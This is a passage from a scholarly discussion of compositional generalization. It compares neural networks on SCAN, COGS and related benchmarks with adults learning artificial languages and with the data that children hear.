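Wold and colleagues, who cite Pinker for the incompleteness requirement, set out to separate the effect of the training data from that of the network's design. They enlarged SCAN to eight verbs and gave every command two halves, joined by "and" or "after". Each half has one verb, with or without phrases such as "twice" or "opposite left". For example, "run twice and jump" means running twice and then jumping, while "sprint right after sprint left" means sprinting left and then right.

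In training commands with "and", one verb, say "jump", never occurs in the first half, where the other seven verbs are equally common. In the test commands, the first half always uses "jump", and all eight verbs are equally common in the second half. For commands with "after", the same holds with the two halves swapped.

The experimenters varied how evenly the verbs fill the second half in training. They measured this by the entropy

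H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of second halves that contain the verb v. If the second half always contains "jump", the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally common verbs give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and all eight give 3 bits, the maximum.

There were two ways of raising the entropy:

- *Adding verbs.* The second half contains one, two, four or eight verbs, all equally common.
- *Mixing.* The experimenters start with "jump" in every second half and give a growing share of sentences to the other seven verbs, divided equally. All eight verbs then occur at every level above zero, however rarely. At 1 bit, "jump" still fills about 86 percent of the second halves and each other verb about 2 percent. At 2 bits, the figures are about 63 and 5 percent.

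Wold and colleagues tested a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which combines information from short stretches of words), a Transformer, and a model with built-in knowledge of verbs. With mixing, they trained each model on 6,000 different commands at every level. With added verbs, they used all the commands the available verbs allowed. They tested the models on 7,056 commands and averaged the results over five runs.

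The three standard models improved steadily as entropy rose, doing poorly at 1 bit and well at 3 bits. At 2 bits, the Transformer scored close to 100 percent with mixing but only about 80 percent with added verbs. The other two models instead gained more between 1 and 2 bits when the increase came from added verbs. Cutting the mixed training set from 6,000 commands to 3,000 made little difference to the Transformer, and larger models did no better.

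Zero entropy is a special case. If "and" were the only conjunction, every training command would have "jump" in its second half, and every output would end with jumping. A learner could conclude that "jump" names the action and "and" joins two commands. It could equally conclude that "and" means "then jump" and that "jump" is an empty word that always follows it. Both readings fit all the data but predict different outputs for "jump and run", so the data give no learner a reason to prefer the right one.

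Wold and colleagues therefore always used two conjunctions. This makes the right reading simpler, because the two kinds of command have "jump" in common. But it does not exclude the wrong reading, since at zero entropy every training command still contains "jump".

The fourth model succeeded at every level, including zero. Jonathan Gordon and colleagues designed it in 2019 so that swapping verbs in a command swaps the corresponding actions in the output. They specified by hand which words are interchangeable, in effect arranging the verbs in a circle. If the model learns "run and jump", it can shift both verbs around the circle until "run" becomes "jump". It then correctly reads a command with "jump" first and another verb second.

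From the seven verb pairs available at zero entropy, such shifts produce seven of the eight pairs in the test. They miss only "jump and jump", because no training pair repeats a verb. The reasoning also works with a single conjunction, so Wold and colleagues' argument that no system could generalize in that case holds only for systems without such knowledge. Like Hadley and Hayward's network, this model succeeds because its designers built in information that the data don't provide. A designer can also instil a bias through training, as Lake and Baroni did in 2023 by training a model on many related tasks.

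### Low entropy and missing combinations

All the standard models did poorly at low entropy, so Wold and colleagues conclude that none of them can meet the incompleteness requirement. Counting the missing combinations shows that the conclusion follows from only one of their two experiments. For either conjunction, each half has eight possible verbs, which gives 64 possible pairs and 16 combinations of verb and position.

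| Entropy | Pairs in training, adding verbs | Missing verb-position combinations, adding verbs | Pairs in training, mixing | Missing verb-position combinations, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 7 of 64 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 64 | 8 of 16 |
| 1 bit | 14 of 64 | 7 of 16 | 56 of 64 | 1 of 16 |
| 2 bits | 28 of 64 | 5 of 16 | 56 of 64 | 1 of 16 |
| 3 bits | 56 of 64 | 1 of 16 | 56 of 64 | 1 of 16 |

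With mixing, the training data contain the same pairs at 1 bit as at 3 bits, and only "jump" in the first half is missing. The models do worse at 1 bit because seven verbs have become rare, though not absent, in the second half. This failure shows that the models need fairly even data, which is a weakness, but it is not evidence about how they cope when a large fraction of combinations is missing.

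With added verbs, low entropy does coincide with large gaps in the training data. At 1 bit, the data lack 50 of the 64 pairs and 7 of the 16 combinations of verb and position, and the models do poorly, as Wold and colleagues conclude. The result at 2 bits is harder to call a failure. The data lack 5 of the 16 combinations, or 31 percent, which is close to the third that Hadley and Hayward withheld in 1995. In half of the test commands, both verbs are in positions where they never appeared in training, with "jump" in the first half and another such verb in the second. The Transformer scored about 80 percent overall, so even if it got all the other commands right, it must have handled at least about 60 percent of these. Whether this meets the requirement depends on what counts as a significant fraction.

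With added verbs, the Transformer had 24,696 different commands to learn from at 2 bits, four times as many as with mixing, so a shortage of training sentences cannot explain why it did worse. The comparison is imperfect because the two Transformers differed in size and shape, but it fits the finding that extra sentences with the same distribution hardly matter.

Wold and colleagues' looser version of Hadley's condition on new positions also makes the gaps narrower. They use no simple sentences, and their training data includes "jump" in the first half of commands with one conjunction but not in the first half of commands with the other. Across the two conjunctions, every verb still occurs in both halves, even at zero entropy. Because "after" reverses the order of the actions, this arrangement also keeps jumping in the same half of the output throughout training.

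The Transformer's success at 2 bits is consistent with the calculations about ideal learners, because a sequence-to-sequence model learns which output belongs to a given command and its training never penalizes it for misjudging how common the command is. For an ideal learner, if all eight verbs could fill the first half of a command equally often, each training command without "jump" there would provide log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, of evidence that "jump" can't go there, which adds up to more than 1,100 bits over 6,000 commands. A person can understand "I said her no" without accepting it as English. Similarly, a model can get a perfect score by interpreting whatever it receives, so its score does not show whether it would overgeneralize in Pinker's sense.

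Gaps in the outputs can still mislead such a model. In the COGS training data, formulas never begin with the meaning of a prepositional phrase, because these phrases never modify the subject. Wu and colleagues suspected in 2023 that models learned this accidental regularity. According to Moisio and colleagues, adding filler words and moving some phrases to the front of the sentence raised accuracy on the "cake on the plate" subjects from 0 to 20.5 percent. The regularity therefore explains part of the models' difficulty with these subjects, but most of the difficulty remains.

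### What variety adds

Moisio and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difficulty to a lack of variety. They distinguish the number of sentences of a given kind from the number of different items that fill the same role. In their version of SCAN, they introduced as many as 90 made-up verbs, such as "qwert", which appeared freely in longer commands, while keeping the size of the training set nearly constant. Accuracy on the withheld uses of "jump" rose from almost zero to as much as 93 percent.

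They then addressed the structural gap in COGS the same way, by adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data. Each row of this table also includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training data | Accuracy on subjects like "the cake on the plate" |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, with prepositional phrases only in objects | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
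| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Artificial noun phrases | 92.4% |

Adding 60 percent more sentences of the original kinds had no such effect. The tenses varied the verbs but not the noun phrases, and the small rise they brought was well within the variation between runs. Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" helped more when they appeared as both subjects and objects, probably because the model could then learn that anything that can be an object can also be a subject. Other nouns help Hadley's child with "otter" in the same way.

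But this kind of success comes from making the training data more complete, so the test meets the incompleteness requirement less well. In the SCAN experiment, "jump" is one of four verbs without the made-up verbs and one of 94 with all of them. The Transformer learns to fill the gap as the gap becomes a smaller part of the grid and more full rows provide examples of what belongs there.

Tests that withhold the same fraction of combinations can also differ greatly in difficulty. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a simulated learner that practised one third of the possible commands, each made from a verb, an adjective and a noun, and was tested on the rest. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, which make 180 commands, it practised 60 and succeeded on 85.1 percent of the others. With a smaller vocabulary that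 made only 48 commands, it practised 16 and succeeded on 29 percent of the others.

Variety matters even when the number of examples stays the same. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) had one network describe objects to another in a code the two had to invent. The objects had two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. When the number of possible objects was large, the networks communicated almost perfectly about combinations absent from their training, even when the experimenters held the number of different training examples fixed. Chaabouni and colleagues warn against concluding from small artificial worlds that networks need special designs. However, they withheld only 10 percent of the combinations, so their result does not show how well networks generalize when many combinations are missing.

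*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports tests that withheld much larger fractions of the possible combinations. The networks learned to imitate mathematical functions, each built from a few components out of a fixed stock. With enough components and a large enough network, they generalized well even when the experimenters withheld more than 99 percent of the possible functions. The number of training functions they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible functions.

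These percentages count whole functions, which correspond to whole sentences in a language rather than to combinations of word and position, so the networks' success is weak evidence about the incompleteness requirement.

Experiments with images come closer, because they withhold some pairs of attributes, such as a colour and a shape, from training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognize both attributes of an object and tested them on the withheld pairs. Networks that had seen between 25 and 75 percent of the pairs typically scored 60 to 80 percent on the others. On most datasets, accuracy exceeded 90 percent only when training included more than three quarters of the pairs. With three values per attribute, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 percent when networks were trained on four times as many images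 of the same pairs. Models pretrained on large image collections did better, but they too improved as the variety of pairs increased.

### When the data permit an answer

Some training sets leave gaps that no network can fill from the data alone. Redhardt and colleagues identify two conditions for filling the gaps in the functions they study. Each component must occur somewhere in training, and the components must not fall into separate groups that never mix. If A occurs only with B and C only with D, different rules for combining components can fit the same training data exactly but give different results for A with C. A learner has no basis for choosing between these rules, for the same reason it could not decide what "and jump" meant.

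Within these limits, very few combinations can be enough. Uselis and colleagues prove this for networks that represent an object by adding one list of numbers for its colour to another for its shape. If the network knows a red square, a blue square and a blue circle, it can compute the missing combination:

red circle = red square − blue square + blue circle.

By repeating such steps, a network can classify every combination after seeing only two pairs for each value, if the values' representations are sufficiently independent and the observed pairs link all the values together. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 pairs could be enough.

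The networks in the experiments needed far more because they did not start with this way of representing objects and developed it only as their training data became more varied. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains why training alone does not guarantee this development. Several solutions may fit the training data equally well, including some that handle new combinations wrongly. The network needs an inductive bias toward the right solution, because the chance of reaching it by luck falls sharply as the number of missing combinations grows.

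The training data a model needs depends on how the parts interact. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a condition under which a model could depict "peacock eating rice" without having seen it. Training must have supplied the inputs needed for each step in constructing the scene, but those inputs can come from other examples, such as "chicken eating rice". In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), by contrast, robots generalized poorly from small training sets that contained every individual part of the instructions. They did much better when trained on 16 tasks that included every pair of parts but left out many of the full combinations.

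*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) sorts cases in the COGS benchmark by whether the training data justify the correct answer, given certain assumptions about which parts are interchangeable. Models fail even on some cases where the data do justify it, so a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the data or the model is at fault.

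Wei's results suggest that an average score can also fail to show which structures a system has learned. The system scores 41.4 percent on one SLOG category, but it gets every sentence right in six of the category's ten structural patterns and every sentence wrong in the other four. In the failing patterns, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?", the verb lacks an object after it in a way that never occurs in training.

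Even when every combination appears in training, its frequency matters. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers to apply sequences of operations, such as sorting letters and then removing the consonants. Accuracy fell steadily as the training and test data differed more in how often each operation appeared at each position. Similarly, in Wold and colleagues' results with mixing, combinations that were rare but not absent caused trouble. Redhardt and colleagues also found that a few rare components did harm, while a few very common ones did not.

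Pruthi and colleagues show that a combination withheld from training may not be new in effect, because the training data may still include another sequence with the same result. When the operations were chosen so that no two sequences had the same overall effect, Transformers trained to write only the final result scored exactly 0 percent on new sequences, while those trained to write every intermediate step as well scored almost perfectly. With more natural operations, different sequences often produce the same result, and the Transformers without intermediate steps appeared to generalize. Their accuracy rose from about 0 to roughly 80 percent as more of the test sequences had an equivalent in training.

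Larger language models also do better on new combinations when the parts have appeared elsewhere in training. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could find two-step programs that were absent from its training. Within 64 attempts, it solved 25.1 percent of the tasks whose outer operation had also appeared in one-step training programs, and 13.2 percent of those whose outer operation had not.

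If the data have to contain so much, a test that withholds some of it may be unfair. In 2019, Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed that a test is fair only if the training data show every operation applied to every kind of argument it takes in the test. By this standard, it is fair to test "hedgehog" as an object, because the word works like any other noun, but unfair to test "the cake on the plate" as a subject. Moisio and colleagues find this too strict, since it would rule out expecting any structural generalization from a model. They point out that people readily understand a sentence with a subject of more than thirty words, even if they have never encountered a subject with that structure. But those people have years of experience with English, whereas a Transformer that starts from random weights has only the sentences in its training set.

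## People given the same artificial tasks

The argument from human learning assumes that people would pass the tests set for machines, but researchers have seldom given people those tests. Testing English speakers on SCAN would show little, because they already know what "jump twice" means. For *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), Lake, Linzen and Baroni therefore made a small version with invented words and asked adults to learn it from fourteen examples.

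### Fourteen examples

Thirty adults, recruited online, read strings of invented words and answered with rows of coloured circles. Four of the words each named a colour, and three others did something to the words around them. The experimenters shuffled the words and colours for each participant. One assignment looked like this:

| Instruction | Correct answer | What the new word does |
|---|---|---|
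| dax | yellow | names a colour |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow | repeats the colour before it three times |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red | puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow | gives its two sides in reverse order |

The fourth colour word, "gazzer" (green), appeared only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN, but every test instruction included it. Participants learned "wif", "zup" and "kiki" separately, from two examples each, and then had to combine them. The examples stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them.

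Sorting the examples by word and position shows how much was missing. For "zup", participants saw "blicket zup fep" and "fep zup dax":

| | Before "zup" | After "zup" |
|---|---|---|
| blicket | shown | not shown |
| fep | shown | shown |
| dax | not shown | shown |
| gazzer | not shown | not shown |

Four of the eight combinations are missing, and the two test instructions, "dax zup gazzer" and "gazzer zup blicket", use exactly those four. The same is true of "kiki". Participants still answered 83.3 percent of the "zup" items and 86.4 percent of the "kiki" items correctly. This supports the incompleteness requirement better than the experiments on new nouns and verbs do, because the learners in those experiments could rely on a whole language of other words.

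Two things made the gaps easy to fill, however. Participants had seen all four colour words on their own, each paired with one circle, so they had good reason to treat them as interchangeable. They had also seen only two examples of "zup", so it was unsurprising that "dax" never came before it. The networks of Wold and colleagues, by contrast, were trained on thousands of commands, none of which was a verb on its own.

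In the last stage, when participants combined the three words, they got 76 percent right. They got 72.5 percent right on the two longest instructions, which were longer than any example. Recurrent networks trained on the same fourteen examples never exceeded 2.5 percent.

The human figures exclude five people who failed attention checks and 13 percent of the remaining data, which came from stages where participants had not mastered the examples. With all the data included, overall accuracy falls to 72 percent. Excluding people who never learned the examples is reasonable when studying how learners generalize, but the lower figure better estimates how many answers an ordinary group of adults would get right.

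The mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, the participant had translated word by word, as if "wif" or "zup" named a colour too. In 23.3 percent of the mistakes with "kiki", people kept the two sides in their original order. Lake and colleagues suspected that people already had these preferences before the experiment, so they asked 29 other adults to guess the meaning of seven instructions without any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word its own single colour and kept the circles in the order of the words.

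In a separate experiment, people weakened such assumptions when the evidence went against them. When "dax" meant red and only red and blue circles were available, 18 of 22 participants answered the new word "zup" with one blue circle. They became less inclined to give a new word a new meaning when they had seen two words share a meaning, or when there were more colours to choose from.

People therefore filled the gaps with the help of an inductive bias they already had before the first example. The bias suits colour words but misleads people about words like "kiki", and this task happened to contain more colour words.

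### A network that practises on small languages

Adults have already learned thousands of words when they attempt the task, while a network that starts from random weights and sees only fourteen examples has learned none. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) gave a network practice in learning new words. The paper's human results come from the 2019 experiment, now reported as 80.7 percent correct over all ten test instructions, so they are not a replication.

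The training works as follows:

1. A program makes up a small grammar with four colour words and three words that act on their neighbours according to random rules.
2. It writes fourteen examples and ten test instructions in that grammar.
3. The network, a small Transformer, receives a test instruction and all the examples together as one long input, and produces an answer.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's connections towards the intended answer and moves on to other grammars, 100,000 in all.

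"Dax" may mean yellow in one grammar and be an instruction to repeat its neighbour in the next, so the network gains nothing by memorizing what it means. It has to get better at working out meanings from the examples it is given, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. After training, the experimenters froze the network's connections and tested it on the grammar they had used with people, which they had kept out of the training.

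Lake and Baroni also wanted the network to make human mistakes. In 80 percent of cases the intended answer was the correct one. In the others it was either a word-by-word translation or the result of applying the rules with some of their arguments possibly swapped. When they drew answers from the network in proportion to the probability it gave them, the results compared with people's like this:

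| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Word-by-word translations, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Original order kept, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is unsurprising, since Lake and Baroni chose the 80 percent to resemble human accuracy. The errors match less well. It is more impressive that the same instructions were hard for the network and for people (a correlation of 0.79 over the ten), and that the network could do the task at all. When it gave only its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9 percent. The same kind of Transformer without the practice scored zero in every run.

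These results don't tell us whether people solve the task as the network does. A rule-based program that knew the correct grammar, and made the same two kinds of error, predicted the human answers about as well as the network did. The network was better than the program at predicting people's guesses when there were no examples, but it had trained on other participants' guesses for that test. A further test included situations that made people less likely to assume that a new word has a new meaning. People gave new words new meanings 68 percent of the time, while the network did so 98 percent of the time.

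Practice of this kind also helps on the standard benchmarks. Lake and Baroni trained networks on SCAN and COGS while repeatedly shuffling the meanings of words, which reduced errors on new uses of familiar words to below 1 percent. They chose which words could swap meanings, such as the 406 common nouns in COGS, so they supplied part of the bias themselves. The networks got everything wrong on the longer commands in SCAN and the new sentence structures in COGS.

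Such networks can develop other human habits without being trained to. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* describes a network trained on many tasks that could then handle combinations of colour and animal missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when similar examples were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed with others.

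### The reply of 2026

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) kept the same fourteen examples and tested a network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers on more instructions. One instruction it often got wrong has the form "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", for which the answer is three greens followed by yellow, green, yellow. Over 4,320 ways of assigning words and colours, the network got it right 1,993 times, or 46 percent. In another 24 percent of cases its answer fit a grouping of the words that the grammar does not intend, and in the rest it fit no grouping.

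Goodale and Mascarenhas find this striking because the network had succeeded on "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which differs by one word. But that instruction was a poor test, because its answer is six green circles and a learner who ignores the reversal required by "kiki" will also get it right. It is also one of the two longest instructions behind the human score of 72.5 percent, so that score partly overstates people's ability too.

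The problem is widespread, so the evidence does not depend on a single example. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated test instructions from 100 random seeds and tried each with every assignment of words and colours. The network got 51 of them right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

Accuracy also depended on which colour was held out, although colours are arbitrary labels in this task. On the troublesome instruction, accuracy was 62 percent when the held-out colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow. Brenden Lake suggested in an email that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised overall accuracy from 46 to 64 percent, and accuracy for yellow to 41 percent, so the order explains some of the failures, but many remain unexplained.

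The network also failed on rules just outside the range of lengths it was trained on. Every training rule had produced between two and eight circles, and the network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without rules of length four, it could not reliably handle that length either, despite training on shorter and longer rules. This resembles a test on withheld word combinations, except that the training left out rules.

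Lake and Baroni had reported over 99 percent accuracy on 26 rules absent from training, but those rules all had length eight, within the practised range, and the test applied each one only to single colour words. The network can learn a new rule similar to those it has practised, but has trouble when the rule or the instruction differs more. Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published an answer to the reply, though they wrote in 2023 that their method does not automatically handle unpractised forms of generalization.

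Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new instructions. They expect that people who had seen rules for three and five repetitions would have no difficulty with four, and they are probably right. It is less clear how people would do on the hundred random instructions, since they got about a fifth of the original ones wrong. The reply shows that the network falls short of the grammar, but without testing people on the same instructions, we can't tell how far it falls short of them.

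Goodale and Mascarenhas have a second objection, which no further testing could answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why no mind understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". A network can be trained to handle both sentences, but the training does not explain why every mind that understands one also understands the other. The objection is fair to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, but it matters less for the incompleteness requirement, which is a condition on tests of behaviour.

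### What adults bring to the task

The untrained networks had only the fourteen examples to learn from, whereas the participants also spoke at least one language, had been to school, and could guess that an experimenter's examples would follow rules. The participants' success shows that an educated adult can fill large gaps in a small new system. It does not show that anybody could do so while learning a first language, and it gives no reason to expect the same from a network that starts from random weights. Lake and Baroni offer their network as a model of adult skill and say that its training is not a plausible account of how children acquire that skill.

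Phillips and Halford (1997) had already taken up the problem in *Systematicity*. A reviewer of Phillips's work had doubted that any evidence could establish how systematic people are, because experimenters cannot control what participants already know. There was also evidence that most people correctly infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q" when the sentences are about familiar things, but that far fewer do so when the sentences are abstract. If people followed only the form of the argument, its content would make no difference.

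Phillips and Halford replied with an experiment by Halford, Bain and Maybery that used meaningless materials. Each of the four tasks had four nonsense strings, such as PEJ and BIP, and two shapes. Participants saw a string with a shape, predicted which string would follow, and then learned the answer. Unknown to them, the strings stood for the corners of a square, and the shapes stood for horizontal and vertical moves. After going through the eight string-shape pairs up to six times, they began the next task, which had new strings and shapes but the same hidden square.

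Someone who has grasped the structure needs very little information in a new task. If PEJ with a triangle leads to BIP, then BIP with a triangle must lead back to PEJ, and the other two strings must lead to each other. One example of the second shape then determines all the remaining answers. In the first run through the eight pairs, this person would guess only twice, once among three strings and once between two, making 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.2, errors on average. Someone who had noticed only that no string leads to itself and that no pair comes up twice would average 3.34 errors.

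The twelve participants averaged 2.00 errors on their fourth task. Evidently, either they had carried over only part of the structure or only some of them had carried it over. The evidence is limited, because there were only twelve participants and the difference from 3.34 is significant only on a one-sided test. Phillips and Halford then gave a standard network far more help. They trained it on one task and retrained it on seven of the eight pairs of the next, keeping most of what it had learned. The network learned all seven pairs in four of ten runs, but it got the eighth pair wrong in all four.

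The nonsense strings kept participants from using what they knew about the content, as Phillips and Halford intended. But participants still had a lifetime's practice at finding patterns, and they had three tasks in which to learn the structure before the fourth, which had missing pairs. Those earlier tasks make the design resemble the training of Lake and Baroni's network. Participants could fill in the missing pairs because the earlier tasks had been complete, whereas a network in an ordinary test of systematic generalization has only one training set.

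Adults may rely partly on their schooling in such tasks. In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021), Nam and McClelland taught 271 adults without Sudoku experience to find the digit that belongs in one marked cell of a Sudoku grid by ruling out every other cell in its row or column. Participants received a tutorial on one example, then 25 practice puzzles with an explanation after each mistake. The practice puzzles always had the marked cell in the same place and drew the answer from the same four digits. The 64 test puzzles varied both, and some required working along a column after practice on rows, or the reverse.

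Only 88 of the 271 people, about a third, could solve the puzzles reliably by the end of practice. These 88 generalized well. New digits had no measurable effect on their performance. Switching between rows and columns at first lowered their accuracy to about 85 percent and made them about 25 percent slower, but they soon recovered. Moving the marked cell slowed them by 6 to 8 percent throughout the test. Most had found the method within ten practice puzzles. When they described it afterwards, raters judged 79 percent of their explanations valid, compared with 12 percent for people who had only narrowed the answer down to two digits.

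Of nine mathematics subjects, only high-school algebra and geometry independently predicted success. Forty participants had taken neither, and none was among the 88, though we would expect thirteen at the average rate. This doesn't prove that algebra lessons teach people to generalize, since people who take algebra differ from others in many ways, and the two subjects together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores. Nam and McClelland suggest more cautiously that people gradually learn, partly through formal education, how to turn instructions and explanations into general rules.

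Formal education cannot explain how a two-year-old uses a new noun in a new role, so at least one kind of systematic generalization does not depend on formal education. But the tests for machines are more like the Sudoku task than like ordinary conversation, and most adults did not meet the standard attributed to people on the Sudoku task.

Nam and McClelland compared people with a network designed to treat all cells of the grid alike. The network solved puzzles with a new marked cell almost perfectly but solved none with new digits. Once Nam and McClelland had made it treat all digits alike as well, it no longer failed on new digits. Like Hadley and Hayward's network with its built-in roles, it generalized exactly where it had been designed to. People did slightly worse after some changes and no worse after others, which fits neither a learner with such built-in features nor one that learns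 everything slowly from examples.

### Regular and irregular languages

How well people fill gaps also depends on the language they are learning. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) compared people and networks on ten small languages that earlier participants invented while playing a communication game. Each language had labels for 23 scenes in which one of four shapes moved in some direction. In the most regular languages, part of the label stood for the shape and part for the direction, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui". In the least regular, the same shape could be "kuim" when it moved one way and "goom" when it moved another.

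A hundred adults, ten for each language, had learned the labels and then named new scenes. Galke and colleagues gave the same material to GPT-3.5, an older language model, and to 1,000 small recurrent networks that started from random weights. The new scenes had no official labels, so the researchers measured whether a learner gave similar labels to similar scenes. People, GPT-3.5 and the small networks all did this more consistently when the language was more regular. For one scene in a fairly regular language, most people and GPT-3.5 produced "muif-i", and a recurrent network produced "muif-a". For a scene in an irregular language, the learners' answers included "kokoke", "tik-tik" and "seefe".

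The small networks had no first language and no schooling, so a learner can benefit from regularity without either. Comparing them with adults therefore tells us more about learning in general than comparing adults with a pretrained model would. However, the comparison covers only ten languages, and a shared trend does not mean equal ability. People made errors on 33 percent of the labels they had studied, compared with 14 percent for the recurrent networks after 100 rounds of training and 7 percent for GPT-3.5, whose input included the labels.

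When the language had no pattern to extend, people invented labels that other learners did not share, so most of them would have failed a test that accepted only one label as correct. Galke and colleagues predict that children will also benefit from regularity, but in 2024 they were still preparing the experiment to test this.

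## What children hear, and what models learn from as much text

Adults can fill large gaps in a small artificial language, but the argument from human learning concerns first languages and assumes that children's data have large gaps too. The number of words children hear gives a first idea of how much data they have. Betty Hart and Todd Risley followed 42 American children from age one to three. They estimated that by age three a child of professional parents has heard about 30 million words, a working-class child 20 million and a child in a family on welfare 10 million. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, note that even the lowest figure is ten times the size of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of printed American English. For age five, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument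 for Neural Language Models*, cite three studies that estimate 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million words.

In a natural language, a few words are very common and most are rare, so even a large sample leaves many cells empty in a grid of words and positions. If all words were equally common, ten million of them would fill the grid many times over.

### Where the gaps fall

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Over 40 percent of the different words in the Brown Corpus occur only once, so none of them appears there in more than one grammatical position.

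The linguist Charles Yang (2013), in *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, applied this law to a dispute about "a" and "the". Most singular nouns that can follow one can also follow the other, which gives each noun two cells. Yet only 20 to 40 percent of the nouns in young children's speech appear with both, and some researchers concluded that children were repeating memorized phrases. Yang calculated what to expect if speakers combine the words freely. Suppose that a noun makes up a share *p* of the *S* noun phrases in a sample and takes "a" in a share *d* of its uses. The chance that it appears with both is

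1 − (1 − *dp*)^*S* − (1 − (1 − *d*)*p*)^*S* + (1 − *p*)^*S*.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that the noun never appears with "a" and never with "the". The last term corrects for counting twice the case where it doesn't appear at all. Zipf's law supplies *p*, so the calculation needs only the size of the sample and the number of different nouns. Yang (2018), in *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition*, gives figures for six children and the Brown Corpus, including these:

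| Source | Noun phrases | Different nouns | Nouns with both, observed | Nouns with both, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naomi | 884 | 349 | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Adam | 3,729 | 780 | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Nina | 4,542 | 660 | 46.7% | 45.1% |
| Brown Corpus | 20,650 | 4,664 | 25.2% | 26.5% |

Professional writers use a smaller share of their nouns with both "a" and "the" than Adam does, so a low share doesn't indicate a weak grammar. It mostly reflects how often the average noun occurs. Mothers' speech has similarly low shares, so children learn from data with the same kind of gaps.

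In this small grid, the first step of the argument from human learning is true of combinations as well as sentences. About 34 percent of the 1,560 cells for Adam's 780 nouns are empty, almost the same fraction as Hadley and Hayward withheld from their network. A larger sample doesn't necessarily have a smaller share of empty cells, because it also includes more rare nouns. In the Brown Corpus, about 37 percent of the cells are empty.

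The gaps are very unevenly distributed, however. Yang reports that nouns favor one of the two words over the other by a factor of about 2.5. With that ratio, the formula gives the following results for a sample like Adam's:

| Rank of the noun | Expected occurrences | Chance of appearing with both "a" and "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 5 | 75% |
| 200 | 2.6 | 44% |
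| 500 | 1 | 13% |

The tenth most common noun would be missing from one of the two positions by accident in only about one in 2.5 million samples. Gaps in natural speech therefore usually involve rare words, like "otter" in Hadley's zoo story, which the child has hardly heard in any position. In Hadley and Hayward's training sets, by contrast, the twelve names occurred more than 200 times each on average, and eight of them never appeared in one of the two positions. Adam's sample and theirs are equally incomplete by the count of missing combinations of noun and position, but a gap in theirs is much stronger evidence that the language forbids the combination.

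"A" and "the" are a mild case, because few nouns occur much more often with one than with the other. But a word like "spoon" is an object far more often than a subject. If a noun were an object fifty times as often as a subject, it would have a 36 percent chance of never being a subject in a sample of this size, even if it were the tenth most common noun. So even common words can have gaps in their rows because of what they mean, although a child who hears millions of words will eventually hear most of these combinations.

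### Whether children fill these gaps

Yang tested whether memory alone could explain children's phrases by building a model that could only repeat word pairs from 1.1 million utterances addressed to children, roughly what a child has heard when it begins to combine words. In all nine samples of early child speech, the model used fewer nouns with both "a" and "the" than the children did. Children evidently go beyond the pairs they have heard, and sometimes they go too far. Yang mentions phrases such as "a blood" and "a dirt" from children who otherwise combine the words freely.

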